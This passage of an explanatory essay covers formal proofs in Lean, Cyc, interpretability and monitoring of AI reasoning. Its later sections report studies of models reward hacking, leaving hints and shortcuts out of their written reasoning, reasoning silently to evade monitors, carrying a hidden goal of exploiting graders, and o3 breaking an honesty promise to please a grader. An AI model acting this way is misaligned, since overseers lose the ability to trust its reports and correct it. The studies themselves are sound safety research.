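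In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned by trial and error which tactics to use. Here is how it would approach Euclid's theorem that the primes never run out:

1. **Input.** AlphaProof receives the theorem in Lean: for every whole number n, there is a prime p that is at least n.
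2. **Proposal.** A network with 3 billion weights reads the current goals. It suggests several tactics and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be. One useful tactic is to let p be the smallest factor of n! + 1 other than 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. If n is 4, for example, n! + 1 is 25 and p is 5.
3. **Check.** Lean runs each tactic. A tactic that doesn't apply fails, while one that does leaves new goals, in this case to show that p is prime and that p is at least n.
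4. **Search.** Each successful tactic starts a branch, and AlphaProof spends most of its time on the branches that the network rates as promising. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, AlphaProof has to prove them all.
5. **Learning signal.** Every tactic costs one point, so shorter proofs score higher. If a goal splits into parts that need three and five more tactics, the score from there is −5, because only the longest branch counts. Training then makes the network more likely to choose tactics that led to completed proofs.

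AlphaProof's network first learned to predict 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. Learning by trial and error required more material, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. Unfaithful translations did little harm because they still gave AlphaProof definite statements to prove or disprove. The trial-and-error training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 TPUs for 20 days.

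For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates variations on the problem and trains on them before trying again. On two sets of competition problems, the share solved was 15 percentage points higher with this method than with a 12-hour search on one TPU.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the contest. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and their combined score matched a silver medallist's. But people translated the problems by hand into Lean, a formal language for writing proofs. The computation also took days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

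### What Lean guarantees about the 2026 proofs

Two years later, AI was settling famous open problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems, produced by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems.

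One of the papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation method is NP-hard. Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. The disproof means that the worst-case time needed to solve satisfiability problems, which limit rule-based reasoning, grows more slowly than most theorists had believed. All three results have proofs in Lean.

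A proof that passes Lean shows that its formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, provided that the proof contains no placeholders or added axioms and the checker works correctly. This is stronger assurance than a human referee can give for a long argument, but it applies only to the formal statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample to the Lean version.

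An expert can easily spot such a mistake in two lines, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. When the company Axiom had AI put the classification of finite simple groups into Lean, the definitions behind the statement took about 5,600 lines. According to Xena, nobody is known to have claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

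In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

A proof in Lean also doesn't establish that the written proof beside it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compare the Lean and written versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up, and show that the two arguments do not correspond. An AI translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it, which still proves the formal theorem but leaves the original reasoning unchecked. They also prove that faithful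 translation is, in general, harder than any computational problem. This result concerns all possible texts and doesn't prevent an expert from checking one particular statement.

The checking software can have bugs too. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, always leads to 1 eventually. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of an independent checker because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report.

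Lean now comes with a checker called con-leche. A proof in Lean shows that con-leche never accepts a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. However, de Moura warns in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that bugs may remain in the compiler and other software that con-leche relies on. Mathematicians used con-leche in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner, who created con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) not having seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

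A proof can also be correct without anyone understanding it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, wrote after a first look at the proof: "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics." Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had so far understood almost none of the October proofs.

Translation into Lean, once the slowest part of formal mathematics, has become much faster. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a swarm of Anthropic's agents took 11 days in the summer of 2026 to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 13 million lines of code. By November the same job took 30 hours. Axiom found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers during its work on finite simple groups.

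### Lenat and Marcus's plan for Cyc

The case that Lenat and Marcus made in 2023 for joining language models to Cyc covered far more than mathematics. They argued that language models are trained to be plausible rather than correct, while Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and the source of each fact. They listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have:

| Area | Abilities |
|---|---|
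| Reasoning | Deduction, induction, analogy, inference to the best explanation |
| Expressing ideas | "Every" and "some"; beliefs, hopes and possibilities; different contexts |
| Handling disagreement | Revising conclusions, weighing arguments for and against |
| Understanding itself and others | Explaining its answers, modelling other minds, knowing what it knows, following explicit ethical principles |
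| Practical abilities | Enough speed, enough skill with language and the physical world, broad and deep knowledge |

Lenat and Marcus suggested five ways for Cyc and a language model to work together. Cyc could check the model's claims, generate true statements to train it on, draw further conclusions from a conversation, and supply explanations with sources. The model could translate English into Cyc's logical language. When Cyc's developers had GPT-3 translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the output looked impressive but represented the date as touching the object. Lenat and Marcus thought that even this faulty logic might give Cyc a better start than the English sentence alone.

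A project with the Cleveland Clinic gave some practical support for using Cyc to provide explanations. Statistical methods found many unreliable links between genetic mutations and diseases, and Cyc then searched for a chain of causes that could account for each link. For example, a mutation might affect a protein and, ten steps later, weaken bone. These chains often predicted something else, such as slightly raised vitamin D, that researchers could look for in the patients' records.

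Three of the five suggestions have since worked in mathematics, using systems other than Cyc. The proof assistant Lean checks what models produce, and models can translate ordinary mathematics into its formal language. DeepMind's geometry system AlphaGeometry learned from theorems that a symbolic program had generated.

Mathematics suits this approach because its rules have no exceptions. Cyc's common-sense rules are only usually true. From rules such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile", it can argue that a parent watching a daughter's first steps is smiling. The result is a strong argument rather than a proof, and it weakens as the chain of rules grows. If each of ten independent steps holds 95 percent of the time, all ten hold only about 60 percent of the time. Translation errors also matter more in Cyc, because a mistranslated fact would put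 a false statement in its knowledge base, while a mistranslated problem was a harmless exercise for AlphaProof. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told Scientific American that trying "to turn common sense into math" was almost surely a bad idea. Even a valid proof about a medical device applies only to the written model of that device.

### Which part deserves the credit?

Marcus thinks the success of combined systems vindicates symbolic AI. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its members in 2025, the vast majority doubted that neural networks alone would reach human-level intelligence. Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, told Scientific American that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with the way networks learn.

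Experiments that remove one part of a system offer better evidence than either side's general argument. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment on AlphaGeometry. AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine works forward from the facts of a problem, much like the forward-chaining engine in the blood culture example. If it can't complete the proof, a language model adds a point to the diagram and the engine runs again. For example, when the problem is to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the model adds the midpoint of the third side, and the engine can then finish the proof.

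For training data, the team ran the engine on nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, which produced 100 million different theorems with proofs. About 9 percent of the proofs needed an extra point, and those taught the model what to add. The team then tested several versions on 30 olympiad problems:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Engine with geometric rules only | 7 |
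| Engine with geometric rules and algebra | 14 |
| The same engine, with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| The same engine, with human-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry: the same engine, with its trained network | 25 |

Without the trained network, the system solves 11 fewer problems, but the engine still solves 14 by itself, and half of those depend on the algebra that the team added. Human-written rules did worse than the network's suggestions, as Sutton would expect. On 231 mostly easier problems the gap was small, with the engine alone solving 92.2 percent and the full system 98.7 percent. The contributions of the network and the engine can't be neatly separated, because the engine also generated all of the network's training data.

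The PAL paper reported a similar test on school word problems in 2022. The system solved 72 percent when Python ran the language model's code, but only about 23 percent when the model had to work out the code's result itself. Models have become much better at arithmetic since then, so the gap shows how much an early model needed the tool.

The symbolic part can also reduce the amount of training data needed. Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, used a network to recognise objects in pictures and a symbolic program to answer questions about their positions. A network alone needed 700,000 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy. Mao's system needed a tenth as many, and it reached 92 percent with 7,000.

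Later results favour the critics on which component finds the answer. In 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a year after AlphaProof reached silver. According to notes in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, the OpenAI model used no tools, including Lean, and had about as much time as the students. OpenAI's model found its proof of local smoothing on 18 October 2026, and the Lean version followed a day later.

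People had to grade the 2025 olympiad answers, and human referees would need years to check hundreds of research papers. OpenAI has withdrawn three of its October papers, none of which had Lean code. This is only weak evidence for Lean, because about 55 percent of the papers had no Lean code, so all three would fall in that group by chance about one time in six. A sign error led to all three withdrawals, which makes the evidence weaker still. A stronger argument for Lean is that it would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign.

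Marcus's argument is therefore stronger on reliability, and Sutton's is stronger on discovery. Lean is compatible with the bitter lesson because its kernel contains rules for what counts as a proof but not for how to find one, so a more capable network can make full use of it.

### Do networks build their own symbols?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that human thought is systematic, so that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary", for example, can also understand "Mary loves John". In a symbol system this follows from the design, because the same rule combines the same parts in either order. A neural network could learn one sentence without the other, and if it learned both, this wouldn't follow from its design. Fodor and Pylyshyn added that a network built to guarantee systematic thought would just be a symbol system implemented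 as a neural network.

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni used invented languages to test whether a neural network could combine known words in new ways. In one language, "dax" meant a red circle, "zup" a yellow one, and "dax fep" three red circles. Someone who grasps that "fep" means "three times" can work out "zup fep" without having seen it. Lake and Baroni trained a standard network on 100,000 small tasks of this kind, changing the words' meanings each time so that memorising the meanings would not help. On a new language, the network gave the systematic answer about 82 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent for 25 people, and it made some of the same mistakes.

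This shows that an ordinary network can learn to combine words systematically, but not that it must. The training rewarded exactly that skill, and the network failed completely on some tests with longer outputs or unfamiliar sentence structures. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that they had asked for an explanation of why thought is systematic, not an example of a network that behaves systematically. Lake and Baroni answer that practice can supply the explanation. People also get years of practice with language, so the brain may not need a built-in guarantee of systematic thought.

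Large language models get no such special training, yet some develop mechanisms that resemble symbols. In 2025 Yukang Yang and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, completes patterns of made-up words such as "ko ti ko, fa mu fa, le bi". The answer is "le", because each group follows the pattern A-B-A. They found three steps:

1. Early parts of the network mark each word as an A or a B, according to whether it repeats.
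2. Middle parts work out that an A comes next, whatever the words are.
3. Later parts look up which word is the current A and output it.

When the researchers disabled these parts, the model did much worse. The A and B work like the variables in a rule, although nobody programmed them.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found in 2025 that several smaller language models add numbers by combining the outputs of many neurons rather than following a general procedure. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range or one that leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. A program with a rule for carrying digits can add numbers of any length, but a model that relies on such patterns may fail on numbers unlike those in its training data.

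These findings bear on Newell and Simon's claim that general intelligence requires a symbol system. Llama's variables come close to their definition of a symbol, since each stands for whatever word fills its role and the model's behaviour depends on it. But the models that added numbers did so without a comparable structure, so a network can use symbols for one task but not need them for another.

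## Finding out what a system knows and why it acted

Researchers found the variable-like structures in Llama by examining the model's internal activity. The same kind of access matters for safety, because tests cover only a small share of the inputs a system may receive. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Transparency in safety-critical systems* gives the example of quicksort, a standard program for sorting lists. It takes roughly 20 million steps to sort a random list of a million items, and a thousand tests on such lists would probably reveal no problem. But rare orderings take hundreds of billions of steps, and an attacker who has read the code can construct one.

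### The view in 2013

The discussion was about *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post by Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The MIRI post summarises a common view of the time that logic-based systems are usually more transparent than statistical ones, and that the most capable methods tend to be the least transparent.

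Muehlhauser quotes Blay Whitby, who wrote in 1996 that the safety problems of knowledge-based systems "are as nothing compared to" those of newer approaches such as neural networks. Whitby argued that people could test a network on many cases but would not normally "ever be able to know exactly how" it worked. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a rejected mortgage applicant suing a bank, alleging that its program discriminates by race. If the program is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why it rejected anyone. If it is a decision tree, a flowchart of questions, an auditor might discover that it relies on whether applicants previously lived in poor districts. Both programs learn from data, so the example compares readable and unreadable results of training, not hand-written rules and learning.

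Muehlhauser doubted that the common view held for systems of every size. A logical system with 200 rules may be easy to understand, but one with 100,000 might not be. He also asked how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the quality of the tools used to inspect it.

### What a rule trace leaves out

MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW accurately showed why the program acted, but they were much weaker evidence that it had acted correctly. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences against infection). The doctor answers no. One rule then concludes that the patient's immune system is definitely not suppressed, and another concludes from this that the patient has definitely not received steroids. MYCIN never asks about steroids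 directly, so if the doctor had forgotten a recent prescription, the program would still have concluded that the patent had definitely not received them.

The trace shows this chain to anyone who asks how MYCIN knew about the steroids, but not why steroids matter. Under the relevant rule, if a patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial and the patient is taking steroids, there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4) and two other bacteria (0.2 and 0.1). Steroids matter because they weaken the immune system, which lets bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body cause disease. MYCIN contained no record of this. Its explanation would have looked just as convincing if someone had typed 0.4 by mistake for 0.04.

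Some of MYCIN's knowledge was in the order of a rule's clauses rather than in their text. Its authors could put a clause about age before one about alcoholism so that the program would not ask whether a small child drank. A reader could easily miss the fact about children behind this order. The order of the rules themselves usually meant nothing. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it often asked one question before another only because one rule had a lower number. A few rules existed only to control when other rules ran. Clancey reports that people other than the original authors found the rule set difficult to modify.

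A single rule could be hard to understand too. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls reading "If the patient is less than 7 years old, then do not prescribe Tetracycline" soon after joining the project. He understood the words but not why the rule was right. It is right because tetracycline can permanently stain growing teeth. A doctor who knows this can decide to accept stained teeth to save a child's life, but a program that has only the rule cannot make that decision.

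Clancey labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He later thought he should have described them as the team's representations of what three doctors knew. He also came to think that whether a program is a "glass box" depends partly on who uses it. A safety auditor may not understand a rule base that an infectious disease specialist can follow, even if the auditor can read every word.

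### Large rule bases

At one minute per rule, a person working full-time could read 100,000 rules in about ten months. Understanding how the rules interact is much harder, and the difficulty grows faster than the number of rules. A base of 200 rules has 19,900 pairs of rules, while one of 100,000 has about 5 billion, and a fault may appear only through a chain of several rules. These counts exaggerate the work, because most pairs are unrelated and a search can find the rules that share a term.

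Maintenance records support Muehlhauser's doubt even for systems with far fewer than 100,000 rules. XCON had become hard to change by the time it had 6,200 rules. DEC divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise, partly because its products had become too complex for one person to keep up with. Cyc's many contexts made it slow to add even one assertion.

These difficulties arise in changing a system rather than in explaining one of its decisions. Even when XCON had grown too large for anyone to predict everything that a new rule would do, an engineer could still trace why it had put a circuit board in a particular slot. This is an advantage over a neural network, whose owners can't simply search for every weight that concerns circuit boards.

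Readable names can also mislead. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that reviewers do worse once they see the source code, because they learn a part's intended purpose from its name and stop checking what it does. The commenter would rather have two teams build the system separately and attack each other's version without seeing the code. Others replied that outside testing cannot establish a claim about every possible input. The worry about names also applies to neural networks, since researchers now name what they find inside them.

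### Why one neuron rarely has one meaning

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called its activations. Early interpretability researchers hoped that each number, or neuron, would represent one concept. They found some neurons in image networks that did, but other neurons encode several unrelated concepts, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists as one of the field's main obstacles.

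The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. It gives each feature a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, instead of its own neuron. Suppose a layer with only two neurons has to record whether a text is in French, whether it is about chemistry and whether it is in verse. The layer can use three directions, 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds the products and treats a negative total as zero.

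| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for French | Reading for chemistry | Reading for verse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French only | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chemistry only | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Verse only | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| French and chemistry | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are right whenever a text has just one feature, although neuron 1 responds to all three and has no single meaning. A French chemistry paper gives two readings of half strength. A French poem about chemistry gives the same readings as a text with none of the features. Researchers call this interference. It causes few errors if the features are rare. If each occurs independently in 1 percent of texts, two or more occur together in only about 3 texts in 10,000. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for many more directions that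 interfere only slightly.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo superposition. It takes the activations h of one layer, turns them into a much longer list z that is mostly zeros, and uses z to rebuild h. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the general equations, which in a common version are

z = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

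ĥ = W₂z + b₂

where ĥ is the reconstruction and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the numbers that training adjusts. Training tries to minimise

(the squared difference between h and ĥ) + λ × (the sum of the entries of z)

The second part penalizes every entry the autoencoder uses, and λ sets how large the penalty is. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that without this penalty, the autoencoder could simply copy the activations. The penalty pushes it to find a small number of patterns that account for each text.

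In the example, an ideal autoencoder would have three entries in z, one for each direction. For a chemistry text, z would be (0, 1, 0), and the reconstruction would be perfect. For the French chemistry paper, z would be (0.5, 0.5, 0), which identifies both features but rebuilds the activations at only half their size.

The autoencoder's entries have no labels, so researchers work out what an entry means by looking at the texts that produce its highest values, or by changing it and watching how the model's behaviour changes. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When they fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude said it was the bridge. Changing a feature gives better evidence than a list of matching texts, because it shows that the feature affects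 what the model does.

Templeton's largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which about 12 million were ever active. It used fewer than 300 features for a typical token and accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60 percent of them. They estimated that finding every feature by this method would take far more computation than training Claude did. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI built an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with its reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

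A feature that looks meaningful may be partly an artefact of the method. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites two worrying results. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same Llama model and data, changing only the random starting values, and found that only 30 percent of the features were shared. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. They accounted for 71 percent of the variation but recovered only 9 percent of the features. On real models, autoencoders with partly random features scored almost as well as ordinary ones on a standard test of interpretability, at 0.87 against 0.90.

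*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) therefore argues that such features are not a unique description of what a network does. They can still be useful, just as two different maps of a city can both get a visitor to the station. But because the description isn't unique, an auditor who finds no feature for deception can't conclude that the model has no tendency to deceive.

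Simpler tools sometimes work better. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a linear probe, a single weighted sum trained to recognise one thing, detected harmful requests better than methods based on sparse autoencoders, so the team gave autoencoders a lower priority. Autoencoders can still find things that researchers didn't know to look for, which a probe can't.

### Circuit tracing

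A list of features shows what information is present in a model but not how the model uses it. Circuit researchers try to find the steps between that information and the model's output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that this work assumes a simpler algorithm can account for a behaviour and a small part of the network carries it out. In one of the best-known examples, from 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified 26 of its 144 attention heads, the parts that move information between words, as involved in the task. Some detected that John appeared twice, others suppressed the repeated name, and others copied the other one.

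That analysis took a lot of work by hand for one kind of sentence. Anthropic's researchers automated much of it in 2025 with circuit tracing, which combines circuits with sparse features. To explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They trained a substitute for part of each layer, built from sparse features that people could try to interpret.
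2. They ran the prompt and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.
3. They removed weak connections and grouped similar features. The remaining graph led from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin".
4. They changed the original model to check the graph. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became "Sacramento".

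The result looks like a chain of two rules, but it applies to one prompt. The team said the method gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In tests on a smaller model, the substitute network predicted the same next token as the original only half of the time. Analysing even a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours. The method also did not explain why the attention heads gave more weight to some words than to others.

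*Unboxing the Black Box* says that research is still limited to toy models or small fragments of larger networks. Claude and GPT-4 were not toy models, but researchers have explained only fragments of them. Even partial inspection can be useful. In another Anthropic experiment from 2025, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in the systems that score its answers. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, with some help from sparse autoencoders. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. The experiment doesn't separate the value of seeing inside the model from the value of having its training data, which a developer has but an outsider usually doesn't.

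Neural networks are less opaque than Whitby expected in 2013, but inspecting them takes a lot of work and misses an unknown amount. An engineer can type one word to find out why MYCIN asked a question, whereas finding out why Claude gave an answer is a research project with perhaps a one-in-four chance of success.

### Written reasoning

An easier way to find out what a language model is doing is to read its reasoning. Most frontier models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the text is part of the computation. But the model also does a lot of calculation between tokens, and none of that has to appear in the text.

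Circuit tracing revealed a gap between how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds and how it says it adds. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the size of the answer while another works out that the last digit is 5. Asked how it got 95, Claude describes the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. MYCIN's explanations could not differ from its reasoning in this way.

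Even so, reading a model's reasoning can catch a lot of misbehavior. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, while it worked on programming tasks. This caught reward hacking far more effectively than looking only at o3-mini's actions and outputs.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) is less encouraging. When researchers added hints about the answers to test questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39 percent. However, a model can use a hint without writing out any steps, so it has no need to mention it. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) say that their team at Google DeepMind helped move the field away from the belief that written reasoning is often unfaithful. In the team's 2025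 experiments, models had difficulty hiding their intentions from a monitor when a task was too hard to do without writing out the steps.

This offers less protection the more a model can do without writing anything down, and that amount is growing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on mathematics problems without letting them show any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

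Training can also make the text less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
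| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | up 26% |
| Shortcuts taken without mentioning them | from 11.2% to 36.4% of all shortcuts |

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that this number grew in line with the signs of shortcuts. It would take 126 by the end. The number mentioned in its text would fall from about 89 to 80, while the number left out would rise from 11 to 46. Someone who relied on the text would think the number of shortcuts had fallen slightly, when it had risen by about a quarter.

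In a similar run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. After the accidental training, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts in its reasoning, which therefore remained worth reading, but the absence of a mention had become much weaker evidence of good behaviour.

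Some models can also leave things out of their reasoning when asked. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can do this better than any later model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test for it did not yet exist.

### Spiking and analog hardware

Nearly all of this research concerns ordinary networks on digital accelerators, where a researcher can stop the program, copy every activation and repeat the run. Moving an ordinary network to another digital chip hardly affects the analysis. With spiking networks, the researcher must also account for time. *Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) explains that these networks can carry information in the number of spikes or in their timing.

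Whether the leaky neuron fired depended on whether two spikes were three or four steps apart. A sparse autoencoder given only spike counts would receive the same input in both cases. Over 20 steps, a neuron can produce 21 spike counts but more than a million spike patterns. A researcher could give the autoencoder every time step, but a layer of 1,000 neurons would then supply 20,000 numbers instead of 1,000. Spiking networks converted from ordinary ones are easier to analyze because each spike count corresponds to an activation in the original network.

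Spiking networks might have one advantage, because few of their neurons are active at once, while sparse autoencoders have to impose that kind of sparsity artificially. But a neuron that is rarely active can still have more than one meaning. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) treats groups of neurons, rather than single neurons, as the units of computation. It also cites one of the few earlier methods, published by Youngeun Kim and Priyadarshini Panda in 2021, which uses the gaps between spikes to map which parts of an image influenced a network's answer. The map doesn't show what the network computed from those parts. Research on spiking networks has produced nothing comparable to the tracing of Claude's path from Dallas to Austin.

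Some chips, such as Intel's Loihi, can learn while in use by changing the network's weights, so an explanation of the network on Monday may not be accurate on Friday unless someone has saved the weights.

Even a new analog chip may not match the network its developers analysed. In the two-by-two grid, one imprecise cell raised the first column's current from 6 to 6.2 microamps. If the next circuit switches on above 6.1 microamps, the chip will act when the digital original would not. If the network had learned to tolerate noise, most features would probably remain after the transfer, but two chips with the same intended weights could still differ on close decisions. Because of noise and drift, repeating the run may not establish what happened.

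A researcher who measures the chip directly can't copy the separate products, because they merge on a shared wire and never exist as individual numbers. The column totals can be recorded, but converting them to digital form and moving them off the chip uses some of the energy that the analog design was meant to save.

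## Setting goals, correcting errors and proving behaviour

Inspection can reveal that a system has the wrong aim, but its developers must then change the aim and check that the change worked. A symbolic planner works towards a goal that someone wrote as a formula, whereas a neural network gets its aims, to the extent it has any, from training.

### Literal goals

A planner searches for a series of actions that will make a goal formula true. Suppose a hospital wants to rid ward B of an infection, and Ann is the only infected patient there. A programmer writes the goal as

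for every patient p: IF p is in ward B, THEN p is not infected

and gives the planner three possible actions:

| Action | Result | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Treat Ann | Ann is no longer infected | 168 |
| Move Ann to ward C | Ann is in ward C | 1 |
| Send Ann home | Ann is in no ward | 2 |

All three actions make the formula true, so a planner that minimises time moves Ann to ward C. But ward C is for transplant patients, whose weak immune systems make an infection very dangerous. The programmer knew this but didn't think to write it down. If the programmer adds a rule that no infected patient may be in ward C, the planner sends Ann home untreated. It chooses treatment only if the goal is for Ann to recover.

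The mistake is at least in a line that other people can read, and the planner can print its plan before anyone moves a patient, so a nurse who read it would object immediately. Review becomes less reliable as plans get longer, because a reviewer can easily miss one bad step among thousands. Replacing the formula with a numerical score doesn't remove the problem, as EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic showed.

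### Goals that networks learn

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually a program or another model, scores the network's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Different aims can earn the same score. In a 2022 experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

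A model can also learn to aim for the grader's approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect, because a reward-seeker and a model that wants what its developers want will act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them in four steps:

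1. They described two fictional worlds. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
2. A language model turned each description into thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers.
3. They trained one copy of the model being tested on each set of documents.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

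The documents described what each side wanted but never showed a model acting on it, so the copies had no example to imitate. The team did not state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

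They then tested early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The model could finish one task only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
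| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

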